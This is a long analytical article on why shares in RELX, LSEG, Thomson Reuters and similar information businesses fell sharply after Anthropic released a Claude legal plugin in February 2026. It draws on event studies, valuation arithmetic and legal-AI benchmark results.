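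Shares in makers of general office software fell after Anthropic released a general office agent, and shares in legal publishers fell after it later released a legal plugin. These are only two episodes, but they fit the idea that investors were responding to what Anthropic released. Michael Kennedy, who leads legal technology research at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, told Goodman that nothing in the plugin was technically new. He thought investors paid attention because it was a polished product with Anthropic's name on it.

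### The slide since February 2025

RELX lost almost half its market value between February 2025 and Tuesday's close, and about four fifths of that loss came before trading opened on Tuesday. The legal market analyst Raymond Blyd pointed out to Goodman that shares in RELX, Wolters Kluwer and Thomson Reuters had all peaked before July 2025, which was before Cowork existed.

Thomson Reuters shares were also falling before Tuesday's sell-off. They lost about 22% in 2025 and about another 18% in the first month of 2026. Tuesday's fall took the 2026 loss to 33%. Earlier that week, National Bank of Canada had cut its target price for the shares from C$300 to C$190.

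When Evans wrote on Wednesday, LSEG's shares were below 7,000p, down more than 40% in a year. Those figures imply a price above 11,000p a year earlier, so the shares had lost more than a quarter of their value by Monday's close. Analysts' forecasts of LSEG's earnings had not changed materially, so the fall was a de-rating, meaning that investors were paying less for the same expected earnings.

LSEG had other troubles besides fear of AI. Evans also mentions the weaker dollar, which reduces the value in pounds of what LSEG earns in the United States, and a move by investors out of stock exchange companies and into European banks. These help to explain LSEG's poor year, but they can't explain its fall on 3 February. The pound rose only 0.3% against the dollar between Monday's and Tuesday's London closes, and investors don't usually move from one sector to another in an afternoon.

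Shares in similar companies were also weak. City AM reported that a UBS basket of European shares thought to be exposed to AI had reached record lows that week, and that the North American software index had just suffered its steepest monthly fall since the financial crisis. In mid-January, a Morgan Stanley basket of subscription software companies was already trading at 18 times forecast earnings, the lowest multiple on record, compared with a ten-year average of more than 55.

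Many estimates of the losses attributed to the plugin include some of this earlier selling. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026) gives a loss of about $1 trillion for US software and services shares, but counts from 28 January, two days before the release. Another common figure, $285bn, is used for at least two different losses. Kahn's *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (2026) applies it to technology shares in the 24 hours after the launch, while Goodman applies it to legal technology shares over five trading days.

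### How an event study works

Economists use an event study to separate a share's own move from the market's. They estimate how the share would have moved on an ordinary day with the same market conditions, then subtract that from what it did. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

- The actual return is the percentage change in the share price that day, plus any dividend.
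- The market return is the percentage change in a broad index, such as the FTSE 100.
- Beta measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall 1.5% when the market falls 1%.
- Alpha is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move.

Researchers estimate alpha and beta from a period before the event so that the event doesn't distort them. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), for example, uses the period from roughly 120 to 20 trading days beforehand.

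RELX closed on 3 February at 2,214p, down from 2,585p, so its actual return was −14.35%. The FTSE 100 fell 26.97 points from 10,341.56, a market return of −0.26%. If RELX had an alpha of zero and a beta of 1, its expected return was also −0.26%, and its abnormal return was −14.35% − (−0.26%) = −14.09%.

Those values of alpha and beta are assumptions, but others give nearly the same answer because the index moved so little.

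| Alpha | Beta | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.13% | −14.22% |
| 0 | 1 | −0.26% | −14.09% |
| 0 | 2 | −0.52% | −13.83% |
| −0.2% | 1 | −0.46% | −13.89% |

The last row adjusts for the existing decline in RELX's shares. A share that loses more than a third of its value in a year falls about 0.2% a day on average. Even if RELX had kept falling at that rate, almost 14 percentage points of Tuesday's fall would remain unexplained. Something other than the market and the existing trend must have moved the shares that day.

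The US software index fell 4.6%, so RELX did almost 10 percentage points worse than software in general. It did only about 1.4 points worse than Wolters Kluwer, its closest European equivalent. Whatever happened on Tuesday affected professional publishers as a group far more than it affected the London market or the average software company.

The calculation can't identify the cause, because the formula removes only the market's effect. The 14% still includes the effects of everything else that affected RELX or its sector on 3 February, including the plugin, any other news about AI, any large fund's decision to sell, and investors' reactions to one another. Researchers link the result to the plugin only by choosing which date to measure, and one who chose Monday, the first trading day after the release, would have found very little.

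An event study can mislead when other news affects a share on the same day. WPP, the British advertising group, fell 8.7% on Tuesday, which an event study would record as a large abnormal return. But its French rival Publicis had published results that morning and fell 8.9%. WPP's fall was probably partly a response to Publicis and partly due to the same fear of AI that hit RELX, and the abnormal return doesn't separate the two.

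### Studies of the sell-off

*The Gross Margin Paradox* (Sharma, 2026) includes an event study of the plugin release itself, covering 135 companies in 18 countries that sell software by subscription over the internet (software as a service, or SaaS). Their buy-and-hold abnormal return, which is the total return from holding a share throughout the period minus the return on a benchmark, averaged −21.31%.

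Sharma then tested which companies lost most over different periods. On the day of the shock, it was those with high betas, whose shares usually swing most with the market. Over five days, it was those with high gross margins, which keep most of their revenue after the direct cost of providing the product. Over thirty days, debt mattered most. The first result suggests that investors began by selling high-beta shares and only later looked at what each company sold.

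The longer periods are weaker evidence about the plugins. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, later in the same week (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*) and made further announcements in late February. A thirty-day return includes the response to all of them. Sharma's sample also consists of software companies, so we can infer little from the average about a credit bureau or an exam provider.

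*AI Agents in Financial Markets* examines one of those later announcements, and its design comes closer to testing a cause. In late February, Anthropic promoted Claude's ability to modernise old business software, including programs in COBOL, a 1959 language many banks still use. The study groups 31 US companies by what they could lose. Over three days around 24 February, eight companies that earn money from maintaining or replacing old systems had an average abnormal return of −6.39%. The average was −2.61% for sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems.

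The most exposed companies fell furthest, as would be expected if the announcement caused the fall. But companies that use old software also fell, even though cheaper modernisation should help them. The benchmark may partly explain this. The study measures returns against seven software and infrastructure companies, and software shares rebounded that week, so a bank whose share price had not moved could show a negative abnormal return. The study describes its findings as exploratory.

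The central banks have described the episode without trying to isolate the plugin's effect. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, attributed a fall of almost 30% in software shares between October 2025 and February 2026 to concern that AI would disrupt the companies' business. BIS's *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026) describes a broad move out of fast-growing companies and into banks, energy and other cheaper shares. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) discusses AI disruption mainly as a risk to funds that had lent to software and services companies.

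Worse profit forecasts probably didn't cause the fall. MSCI's *Markets in Focus* reports that forecasts of short-term earnings growth for US software companies rose throughout February.

### Selling by group

Banks put together baskets of shares that have something in common, which a client can buy or sell in a single trade. A fund that wants to own less of whatever AI might damage can sell a whole basket without judging each company separately. The sale puts downward pressure on every share in the basket, whatever the company's business. This would explain why a legal plugin affected shares in LSEG, Pearson and Experian.

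There is good evidence that hedge funds were selling in this way in the United States. Goldman Sachs can see part of this selling through its prime brokerage, which lends to hedge funds and handles their trades. Fortune (2026) reported on 5 February that its clients had sold more shares in software than in any other subsector since the start of the year. Their net exposure to software, which is the shares they own minus those they have bet against, had fallen from 7% to a record low of 4.2% over the same period.

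Much of the selling was short selling, in which a fund borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. Between 30 January and 5 February, short sales of individual US shares were the largest since Goldman's records began in 2016, and exceeded purchases by about two to one. Those dates, given in *AI Fear Trade?* (Kumaresan, 2026), match the plugin's first week almost exactly. But it was also the fourth week in a row that hedge funds had reduced their holdings of US shares, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds ramp up short bets on US equities*. The plugin seems to have sped up selling that had begun in early January.

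Bernstein's *Software’s Big Sell-Off* called the response "indiscriminate" and warned that investors might be treating durable businesses like exposed ones. UBS observed that the selling had spread from software to media, education and business services, which include Pearson and much of RELX. Olson thought the plugin was less effective than specialist legal products, and wrote that many investors had used it as an opportunity to sell holdings they were already nervous about.

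Group selling can't fully explain the falls, because they were too unequal. RELX lost nearly twice as much as Pearson and more than twice as much as Experian. A fund that sells every share on a list puts pressure on all of them, but some investors must also have singled out the legal publishers. LSEG's fall is the hardest to explain without group selling. RBC Capital Markets wrote that week that an "AI-loser" story had weighed on LSEG's shares since the start of the year.

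Goldman's figures cover its own clients and mainly American shares, so they can't be used to tell who sold RELX or LSEG in London on 3 February. The evidence for London is that share prices moved together. On Thursday 5 February, LSEG rose more than 5% after good results from Tradeweb, the bond-trading business it controls. RELX rose 2.3% and Sage 2.7% that day, though bond trading has nothing to do with legal research or accounting software. Investors may have been buying back the whole group, but an ordinary rebound after two days of heavy selling would have produced much the same pattern.

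## Why would a legal plugin lower the value of information businesses?

The falls may have spread because investors sold the shares as a group, but they still needed a reason to think that publishers, exchanges and credit bureaus had the same problem. The plugin did not include the kind of data the four companies sell, so investors were worried about profits in later years. Investors and analysts gave several separate reasons for this worry, and one can apply to a company when another does not.

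### Why the seller mattered more than the product

Anthropic began competing with companies that build legal AI products on Claude when it started selling a legal plugin itself. Bob Ambrogi of LawSites wrote, in a post quoted by the Law Gazette, that many of these companies had assumed Anthropic would stay neutral. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic unveils Claude legal plugin and causes market meltdown* described the release on 3 February as a shift from supplying models to owning applications and workflows.

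That shift could matter to investors regardless of how well the plugin sorted NDAs. A competitor that builds on Claude has to pay Anthropic and charge its own customers more than it pays. Because a plugin is mostly text files, Anthropic could quickly write one for another profession. Andy Wishart of the contract software company Agiloft told Bloomberg Law that he expected the plugin to be only a first version, and a larger release did follow in May.

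Anthropic also had a financial reason to enter other companies' markets. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculates how much annual revenue Anthropic would need in ten years to justify its May 2026 valuation of $965bn. It would need $386bn if investors require a 10% return and Anthropic eventually keeps 40% of its revenue as cash, and almost $1.5 trillion if they require 15% and it keeps 25%. Even the lower figure is roughly eight times its annualised revenue in May, which was a little over $47bn. Peterson finds that sales of subscriptions and model access could be enough, but only under demanding conditions.

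The calculation came eight months after the sell-off, so it can't show what investors were thinking in February. But Anthropic's $380bn valuation that month was about 27 times its annualised revenue, compared with about 20 times in May, so justifying it already required very fast growth.

Some people in the legal software business thought investors were overreacting to the move. The chief executive of Legora, which sells legal AI built on Claude, distinguished between a plugin and a platform that large legal teams share, though he has an obvious interest in doing so. Sheena Ferrari, the former head of legal operations at Snap, has less of an interest. She told Bloomberg Law that specialist suppliers had spent millions of dollars on connections to other software, and that these connections worked better than Anthropic's.

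### Substitution

The simplest fear is that a cheap general agent will do work for which customers now buy a separate product. A legal department already pays for Claude. It finds that Claude, with good instructions, can review contracts about as well as its specialist software, so it cancels the software or never buys it. Kiran, in *AI apocalypse trade has a buggy logic*, described the worry that companies would eventually build their own tools with Claude instead of using outside services. (Kiran thought investors were overreacting. The column appeared in Reuters Breakingviews, which belongs to Thomson Reuters.)

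Limited budgets also put pressure on information businesses. According to Quilter Cheviot's *The other AI story* (2026), companies usually pay for AI out of IT budgets that are not growing much, so they have to spend less on something else.

AI substitutes have already badly damaged at least one business. Chegg sold homework help built on decades of questions and answers, and AI models could produce similar answers much more cheaply. Chegg's revenue fell by almost 50% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Pretorius in *Data assets in the age of AI*.

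The best reply is that the plugin competes with software for drafting, reviewing and filing documents, not with the research databases that the publishers mainly sell. Law firms spend about 80% of their technology budgets on such software and 20% on research databases such as LexisNexis and Westlaw, according to brokers' estimates that Knoedler cites in *Evenlode's James Knoedler on why markets are mispricing data*. Knoedler manages a fund that owns RELX shares, but RELX's chief executive, Erik Engstrom, made the same distinction on 12 February, when he told analysts that RELX had virtually no revenue from workflow software (RELX, *Full Year Results Webcast*, 2026).

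Thomson Reuters made a similar argument about its own business. In *Legal AI is splitting in two*, Wong (2026), the firm's chief product officer, separates legal work that needs authoritative sources from work that doesn't. A lawyer can check a contract against a company's playbook without reading any case law, but needs case law to argue an unsettled point in court. Wong discusses a test in which Claude drew on Wikipedia while reviewing a contract, and blames the lack of a proper legal database, not the model. Wong was promoting a rival product.

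This reply applies better to the publishers' existing sales than to their growth. RELX attributed the strong growth of its legal division to analytics and tools built on its content. Marchese reported that the threat to Thomson Reuters was mainly to workflow automation, which had become a major source of growth. According to the news report on the LexisNexis site, Morgan Stanley analysts found that most investors expected competition from AI to slow Thomson Reuters' legal business. If Claude takes the market for legal tools, a publisher can keep every subscriber to its database and still grow more slowly than its shareholders had expected.

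### Losing contact with the customer

Disintermediation means that customers bypass a company they used to go through to get a result. OC&C's *The Anthropic Impact and Market Reaction* (2026) gives the example of a law firm that uses an AI agent to review contracts. The agent looks up precedents in another company's database, and the lawyer reads the result in the agent's interface without opening the database. The firm still needs the data, but its lawyers think of the agent as the product.

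The database company then has fewer chances to sell extra features, and it learns less about how its customers work. The lawyers might not notice if a cheaper but adequate database replaced it. OC&C, a strategy consultancy, argues that economic power belongs to whoever controls the workflow, so a data company could remain essential and still earn less. Quilter Cheviot describes the fear that companies will become "passive databases".

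This fear applies to any company whose customers read its data in its own software, including sellers of financial data, so investors also had a reason to sell shares in companies with no legal business.

But a company that owns data others can't get elsewhere can decide who uses it and at what price. Peterson cites the economist David Teece's argument that the profits from a new technology may go to the firms that control what is needed to sell it rather than to its inventor. On this view, the owner of a database that Claude relies on has more bargaining power than Anthropic.

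The companies have used that control in different ways. Engstrom said that RELX would not license out its core content, though it might license small amounts in minor areas. LSEG lets customers use its data inside Claude if they have a licence. Both approaches have risks. Lawyers who spend the day in Claude may make less use of a database they can't reach there, particularly if a rival's database is available. A company that does connect its data can keep selling it, but customers may use Claude instead of the company's own software to view it.

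### Fewer users to pay for

Per-seat pricing ties a supplier's revenue to its customers' headcount. Suppose a firm has 100 lawyers and pays £2,000 a year for each to use a database, or £200,000 in total. If AI lets 80 lawyers do the same work, the bill falls to £160,000, even if the firm searches the database as often as before. The supplier would have to charge each remaining user 25% more to earn the same amount.

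Jonathan McMullan of Schroders gave this as one reason for the sell-off. Charu Chanana, chief investment strategist at Saxo, told Evans that AI simultaneously challenged per-seat pricing, recurring subscriptions and customers' dependence on a supplier's workflow. OC&C expects customers to ask why they pay per user when they could pay for output.

Suppliers can respond by charging for something other than human users. LSEG's chief executive, David Schwimmer, said that if AI agents replaced human traders, each agent would be a licensed customer, according to Markets Media. RELX's risk division already earns over 90% of its revenue from exchanges between computers, which depends little on the number of human users.

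RELX was less clear about legal products. On 12 February, a Bernstein analyst asked how far the company had changed its legal contracts, which it had earlier said it no longer priced per seat. In reply, Engstrom talked about a new science product, which RELX prices by an institution's size and how much research it does. A price like that doesn't fall each time someone leaves, but a customer that has shrunk by a fifth can still ask for a discount at renewal.

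### Thinner margins

A company can also keep all its customers and earn less from them. A customer that can credibly threaten to replace LexisNexis with Claude could negotiate a lower price when its contract comes up for renewal, even if it never switches.

A price cut reduces profit by a smaller percentage when margins are high, but the effect is still large. A company with £100 of revenue and £65 of costs has a 35% margin, close to RELX's. If it cuts prices by 5% and its costs stay the same, its profit falls from £35 to £30, a drop of 14%, which is about how much RELX's shares fell on 3 February.

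*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models this for intermediaries, companies that profit from helping buyers and sellers to find information. It splits their margin into two parts:

margin = m₀ + γ × φ

- m₀ is the margin they earn from infrastructure and other services that customers would still need if information were easy to find.
- φ is friction, the difficulty of searching, comparing and negotiating.
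- γ measures how much extra margin the company earns from each unit of friction.

AI agents search and compare easily, so φ falls and the margin drops towards its floor, m₀. If m₀ is 28 points of a 35-point margin, this effect can cut profit by at most a fifth while sales stay the same. If m₀ is only 10 points, it can cut profit by more than 70%. The study is a stress test of a rapid fall towards that floor, not a forecast.

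Companies may also have to spend more to keep their customers. Thomson Reuters expected to spend over $200m on generative AI in 2025 and again in 2026, according to Marchese. Wolters Kluwer is raising product development spending from 11% of sales to between 12% and 13% this year, Quilter Cheviot reports. Without savings elsewhere, that would reduce its margin by one or two percentage points.

RELX's finance director, Nick Luff, told analysts that the company was paying AI developers more as customers used its AI products, but was using the same technology to cut other costs. He said profit growth could exceed revenue growth by slightly more than before. Whether shareholders keep those savings depends on competition. Rivals can buy the same AI, and customers who know that costs have fallen may expect lower prices.

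### Profits that are harder to predict

Investors can pay less for a company even if they don't expect it to lose customers or cut prices. Investors had paid extra for companies like RELX and LSEG because their steady renewals made profits easier to forecast. McMullan said that investors were repricing these companies as this "visibility premium" eroded, because the speed of AI progress made long-term valuations harder to defend.

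*Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026) explains why past results become less useful when a company adopts AI. An analyst can study how large the effect will be by talking to managers, because it depends on the company's own decisions. The analyst can't learn what kind of business the company will become this way, because that depends partly on competitors. Fortune (2026) wrote in April that investors had started to seriously question the distant profits of growth companies for the first time in a generation.

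Analysts who thought the fall was overdone noted that the companies had reported no bad news. Matthew Martino of Goldman Sachs attributed the software sell-off to a rapid change in sentiment rather than worse business conditions. Morningstar's *Software Stocks* argued that the cost of switching to another supplier still protected companies such as RELX and Thomson Reuters.

However, good results may take years to settle the question. Newspaper shares fell by an average of 95% between 2002 and 2009 and stopped falling only when earnings forecasts did, according to Yahoo Finance Canada's *Goldman issues a blunt warning to beat-up software stock investors*. Ben Snider, the Goldman strategist who made the comparison, said that near-term results would matter but often couldn't disprove a long-term threat. Newspapers are a grim example, though, since many industries have survived similar fears.

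### How a small change in outlook produces a large fall

A simple formula shows why share prices are so sensitive to the distant future:

price = next year's cash payment ÷ (required return − growth)

The payment is the cash a company could give its shareholders next year. The required return is the yearly return investors demand for owning the share, and growth is the yearly rate at which they expect the payment to grow forever. If the required return is 8% and growth is 4%, the price is 1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.04), or 25, times next year's payment.

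A 14% fall takes the price to 21.5 times the payment. This requires the gap between the required return and expected growth to widen from 4 percentage points to about 4.65, which happens if expected growth drops from 4% to only about 3.35%. Ten years after the first payment, the yearly payment would be just 6% smaller than investors had expected.

| Expected growth | Price as a multiple of next year's payment | Change in price |
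|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25.0 | – |
| 3.35% | 21.5 | −14% |
| 3% | 20.0 | −20% |
| 2% | 16.7 | −33% |
| 0% | 12.5 | −50% |

The change is large because most of the value comes from payments far in the future. In the example with 4% growth, 69% of the price comes from payments after the tenth year. Goldman estimates that the figure is about 75% for companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American shares, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI fears drive US stock investors to rethink long-term growth bets* (2026). Goldman calculated that lowering long-term growth by one percentage point would reduce the companies' combined value by about 15%, with a reduction of 29% for fast-growing companies and 10% for slow-growing ones.

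A higher required return has the same effect as lower growth. If investors still expect 4% growth but demand a return of 8.65% a year instead of 8%, the price also falls by 14%. A loss of visibility can lower a price this way. In this formula, uncertainty about growth doesn't lower the price by itself. If growth is equally likely to be 3% or 5%, the average of the two prices is about 26.7 times the payment, compared with 25 times when growth is certain to be 4%. For the price to fall, investors must either dislike the uncertainty enough to demand a higher return, or think bad surprises are more likely than good ones.

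In *AI pain trade prices in perpetual purgatory*, Proud used a fuller version of the formula to work out what investors expected on 10 February. He added a company's debt to its market value, subtracted its cash, and then subtracted the value of the cash that analysts expected it to generate up to 2029. He then calculated what growth after 2029 would justify the remainder. For ServiceNow, an American software company, the answer was 0.9% a year, down from 5.7% at its value the previous year. The median for 76 software, data and professional services companies was also 0.9%, so investors seemed to expect these companies to stagnate rather than collapse.

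Proud called the analysis very rough. He used the same 10% required return for every company, and analysts may not yet have lowered their forecasts. If investors already expected less cash before 2029 than analysts forecast, they were less pessimistic about later years than the 0.9% figure suggests.

The simple formula also assumes that a company grows at one rate forever, and it ignores debt and the investment needed for growth. It gives absurdly high prices when growth comes close to the required return. It also can't show what investors changed their minds about, because different changes can produce the same fall in price. A permanent 14% cut in every payment would lower the price by 14% with no change in growth. A 14% chance that the shares become worthless would have the same effect, if nothing else changed.

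### The case that AI makes data more valuable

Many analysts still held the view, common before 2026, that AI would help companies with reliable data. Even a more intelligent model can't produce an exclusive set of records itself, so it has to get them from the owner. Andrew Nicholas, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, also points out that a person runs one search at a time, while an agent can query several databases at once, repeat an analysis for thousands of companies and keep it up to date. In William Blair's *AI in Information Services*, he predicts that use by machines will grow much faster than the number of human users.

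The price of data could rise as well as the quantity sold. If models and software become cheap and similar to one another, reliable data becomes the scarce input. Knoedler argues that data owners could then raise prices to replace any revenue they lose from their own tools, and that customers could pay the higher prices from their savings on software. UBS made a similar argument about LSEG the day after the fall, and Deutsche Bank about RELX, according to Evans. Both banks expected AI products to increase demand for good data.

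Accuracy matters more when no person checks each step. A lawyer who notices an odd citation can look it up, but an agent may carry the mistake through several more steps before anyone sees the result. For this reason, OC&C expects the need for reliable, auditable data to increase with automation.

There is some evidence from companies outside the London four:

- FactSet said that more than 450 clients were using or trying its connection for AI agents, and that automated requests for data had reached 13 times the previous quarter's level.
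- NIQ, which sells data on consumer spending, reported 25% growth in clients' use of its data in the first half of 2026.
- S&P Global found that growth was 30% higher among customers that had adopted AI more fully. Some were willing to renew at rates 35% to 40% higher to get data in a form that AI systems could use.

Nicholas gives the figures for FactSet and NIQ, and Pretorius gives those for S&P Global. The figures come from companies with an interest in showing that AI helps them, and Pretorius's firm owns shares in S&P Global and LSEG. The S&P Global renewals are the most useful evidence because they concern prices, although Pretorius doesn't say how many customers accepted the increase. If a customer pays a fixed fee, its agents can make 13 times as many requests without generating extra revenue until the contract ends. Nicholas is optimistic about the sector but acknowledges that large-scale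 revenue from AI has taken longer to arrive than he expected.

Suppliers are adapting their licences to this kind of customer. In October, LSEG expanded an agreement with DataBP so that customers' AI tools could request and evaluate LSEG data themselves (Bowie, 2026, *Firms get AI access to LSEG data via DataBP admin layer*).

### When each side would be right

Both arguments can be correct, but for different products. OC&C suggests asking whether an agent would be more likely to make an important mistake without a company's information. If not, the company is vulnerable. A service that summarises public regulations may be vulnerable because an agent can read the regulations itself.

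Pretorius asks how hard the data is to copy and, separately, how hard it is for customers to stop using it. For example, anyone can read a credit rating, but a company that wants to sell bonds usually needs one from Moody's or S&P. The table also includes contract terms, which determine whether the supplier gets paid for heavier use.

| What matters | AI lowers the data's value if | AI raises the data's value if |
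|---|---|---|
| Other sources | An agent can find something close enough in public records or from a cheaper supplier | Nobody else holds the data or can collect it |
| Cost of a mistake | A rough answer will do | One error costs far more than the subscription |
| Ease of switching | The agent can change supplier without anyone noticing | Contracts, regulators or industry custom require this supplier |
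| Basis of the price | Customers pay per employee | Customers pay for what people and agents use |

Owning the data outright may matter less than investors think. Nicholas argues that a supplier can still charge for public information if it has checked it thoroughly, linked it to the original sources and kept a long history of it. This is important for legal publishers because court decisions are public, and Claude users have been able to search millions of them since May. Publishers can still charge for the checking, the commentary and the links between cases, though better models might learn to do some of that work.

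Most information companies sell some products of each kind, which makes them hard for outsiders to value. Pretorius thinks investors may judge S&P Global too much by its desktop terminal, which distributes company accounts and transcripts that other firms also supply. The terminal contributes little to profit, but many investors use it every day.

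## How exposed was each of the four companies?

None of the four companies stood to lose much revenue to the legal plugin itself. They were more exposed to AI in general, but that exposure varied by product within each company. All four sell some products that a general model could partly replace, and others that depend on private records, regulation or official recognition.

### RELX

RELX has four main divisions, and Legal is the third largest. The table uses the figures in RELX's *Results 2025* (2026).

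| Division | 2025 revenue | Share of revenue | Adjusted operating profit | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | £3,485m | 36.3% | £1,305m | 39.0% |
| Scientific, Technical & Medical | £2,714m | 28.3% | £1,035m | 31.0% |
| Legal | £1,806m | 18.8% | £415m | 12.4% |
| Exhibitions | £1,186m | 12.4% | £410m | 12.3% |
| Print (profit is after unallocated costs) | £399m | 4.2% | £177m | 5.3% |

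Legal's share of profit was smaller than its share of revenue because its margin was 23%, compared with more than 37% in Risk and in the scientific division. But Legal was growing fastest. Its underlying revenue growth rose from 1% in 2015 to 9% in 2025, when it contributed £34m of the £143m increase in group profit, almost a quarter. Sales to law firms and company legal departments grew by more than 10%, which RELX attributed to its research platform and the AI assistant built into it.

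Risk is RELX's largest division and probably its safest. US insurers send it records of their customers' past claims, then pay to search the pooled records when they price a new policy. An AI model can't find those records on the web. Insurers might use AI to do more of the analysis themselves, but they would still have to buy the data. The division also uses public records. A competitor could collect those, but it would have to match millions of them to the right people.

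The scientific division publishes the Elsevier journals. RELX's *Scientific, Technical & Medical Investor Seminar* (2026) puts the division's archive at more than 24 million articles, and its share at 18% of published articles and 30% of citations. A drug company can't safely ignore the most cited papers in its field just because its AI model has no access to them. More than 95 of the 100 largest biopharmaceutical companies are customers. The division's search and analysis products are more exposed, because a general model can also find and summarise papers. Many papers are free to read, and other publishers' journals carry more than four fifths of articles.

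Exhibitions brings buyers and sellers together in one place, so AI is little threat to it.

### Contract work

RELX says it has virtually no revenue from workflow software, so even a plugin that reviewed contracts perfectly would have taken little from its existing sales. Such a plugin could still limit what RELX charges for drafting with its own assistant, Protégé.

General models were already good at routine contracts before Anthropic released the plugin. The benchmarking group LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 30 drafting tasks to in-house lawyers and to 13 AI products, seven of them made for lawyers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a reliable draft 73.3% of the time, according to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025). The best lawyer did so 70% of the time, just one task fewer than Gemini, and the lawyers as a group 56.7%.

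The comparison between general and specialist products matters more for RELX. General products were slightly more reliable overall, but the legal products warned about serious risks in 83% of the high-risk drafts, compared with 55% for general products. The legal products also fitted better into the software lawyers already use. A legal department would therefore pay for a specialist product mainly for its convenience and warnings, because the drafts were no better.

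Longer jobs are much harder for AI. The testing company Vals AI runs models on 120 tasks written by the legal AI start-up Harvey. In each task, the model reads a folder of files and must produce finished legal work, which passes only if it meets every criterion. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on 19 November, the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the individual criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks. Anthropic's highest-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.4%.

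The two figures for Gemini are compatible because small errors add up. A model with a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion has only about a 27% chance of meeting 35 in a row, if the errors are independent. Vals AI tested models and not specialist legal products, so the scores don't show which kind would do better. They suggest that a company using Claude for a complicated contract still needs a lawyer to find the last few mistakes.

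### Legal research

Research matters more to RELX because it is what most LexisNexis customers pay for. In July 2025, Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT and three specialist research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Practising lawyers answered the same questions using any resource except generative AI. Law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, supplied the questions and reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians marked the responses without knowing their source.

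Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) found that ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy and the specialist products between 78% and 81%. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that the lawyers scored 71%. The specialist products were better at citing valid and relevant sources, averaging 76% to ChatGPT's 70%. Vals AI took this as evidence that a proprietary database improves a product even when most of its contents are public. But ChatGPT cited better sources on questions that needed very recent information, because it could search the open web.

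The study provides little direct evidence about RELX because LexisNexis did not take part. Thomson Reuters did not take part either, and LawNext reports that neither company explained why. LexisNexis had also withdrawn Lexis+ AI from the published part of Vals AI's first study, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). A company may have good reasons to avoid a test it doesn't control, but investors had little independent evidence that LexisNexis was better than ChatGPT.

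*Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025), an independent academic study, compared LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' products with GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products gave false or unsupported information in response to between 17% and 33% of queries.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, had less favorable results. It compared answers to 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states with a survey that government lawyers compile by hand. Lexis+ AI was right 64% of the time and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI 58%. A standard retrieval system, which searches the statutes and passes the most relevant text to a general model, scored 66% in the detailed results and 70% in the study's summary. Answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%.

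Of the two commercial products, Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws on the government's list and reported 97 that weren't on it. Westlaw AI found 91% but reported 596 that weren't on the list. Omitting a law is probably a worse fault than reporting an extra one, because a lawyer can look up a doubtful citation but may never notice an omission.

The test may be too harsh on both. The government's list had gaps. Afane and colleagues corrected for these gaps when they scored STARA, a research system that some of them had helped develop, and its accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They did not make the same correction for the commercial products. The questions also covered state laws, which are public, so LexisNexis had little chance to benefit from its commentary. Even so, the test would have shown a customer who wanted a survey of state law that a famous database doesn't guarantee a good AI product.

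General models, meanwhile, have improved at harder questions. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 413 research questions that practising US lawyers wrote around new sets of facts. An answer counts as correct only if it contains every required element and its citations pass verification. Of the 13 general models given access to web search and CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, Claude Opus 4.8 did best. It answered 42.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 8.7% without the search tools.

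The difference supports RELX's argument that models need reliable legal sources and can't rely on what they learned in training. But the models found those sources for free. They did worst on questions that required reconciling several authorities or conflicting ones. The 13 models got 20.4% of these fully right on average, compared with 29.9% of the others. LexisNexis sells editors' commentary on how cases fit together, which could help most on these questions.

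On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the best score had reached 55.8% by 5 November, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.8%. Muse Spark 1.3 Max came within half a point of the leader and cost $0.59 a question. None of the products was from LexisNexis, so the scores don't show how much a LexisNexis subscription would add.

A lawyer still can't rely on a system when 44% of its answers leave out something essential or cite a bad source, especially as those answers can look complete. Every answer needs checking, and LexisNexis is an obvious place to do it. RELX therefore seems less at risk of losing subscribers than of having them start their research elsewhere, use LexisNexis mainly for checking and expect to pay less for it.

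### If RELX's legal division were worth nothing

If RELX's legal division had made no profit in 2025, the group's adjusted operating profit would have been £415m lower, a drop of 12.4%. RELX would still have owed the same interest on its debt, so adjusted profit before tax would have fallen by a larger percentage, 13.6%, from £3,059m to £2,644m.

If investors kept paying the same multiple for the remaining profit, the share price would fall by 13.6% too:

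2,585p × (2,644 ÷ 3,059) = 2,234p

RELX closed on 3 February at 2,214p. In one day, the shares lost slightly more than the legal division's entire contribution to profit.

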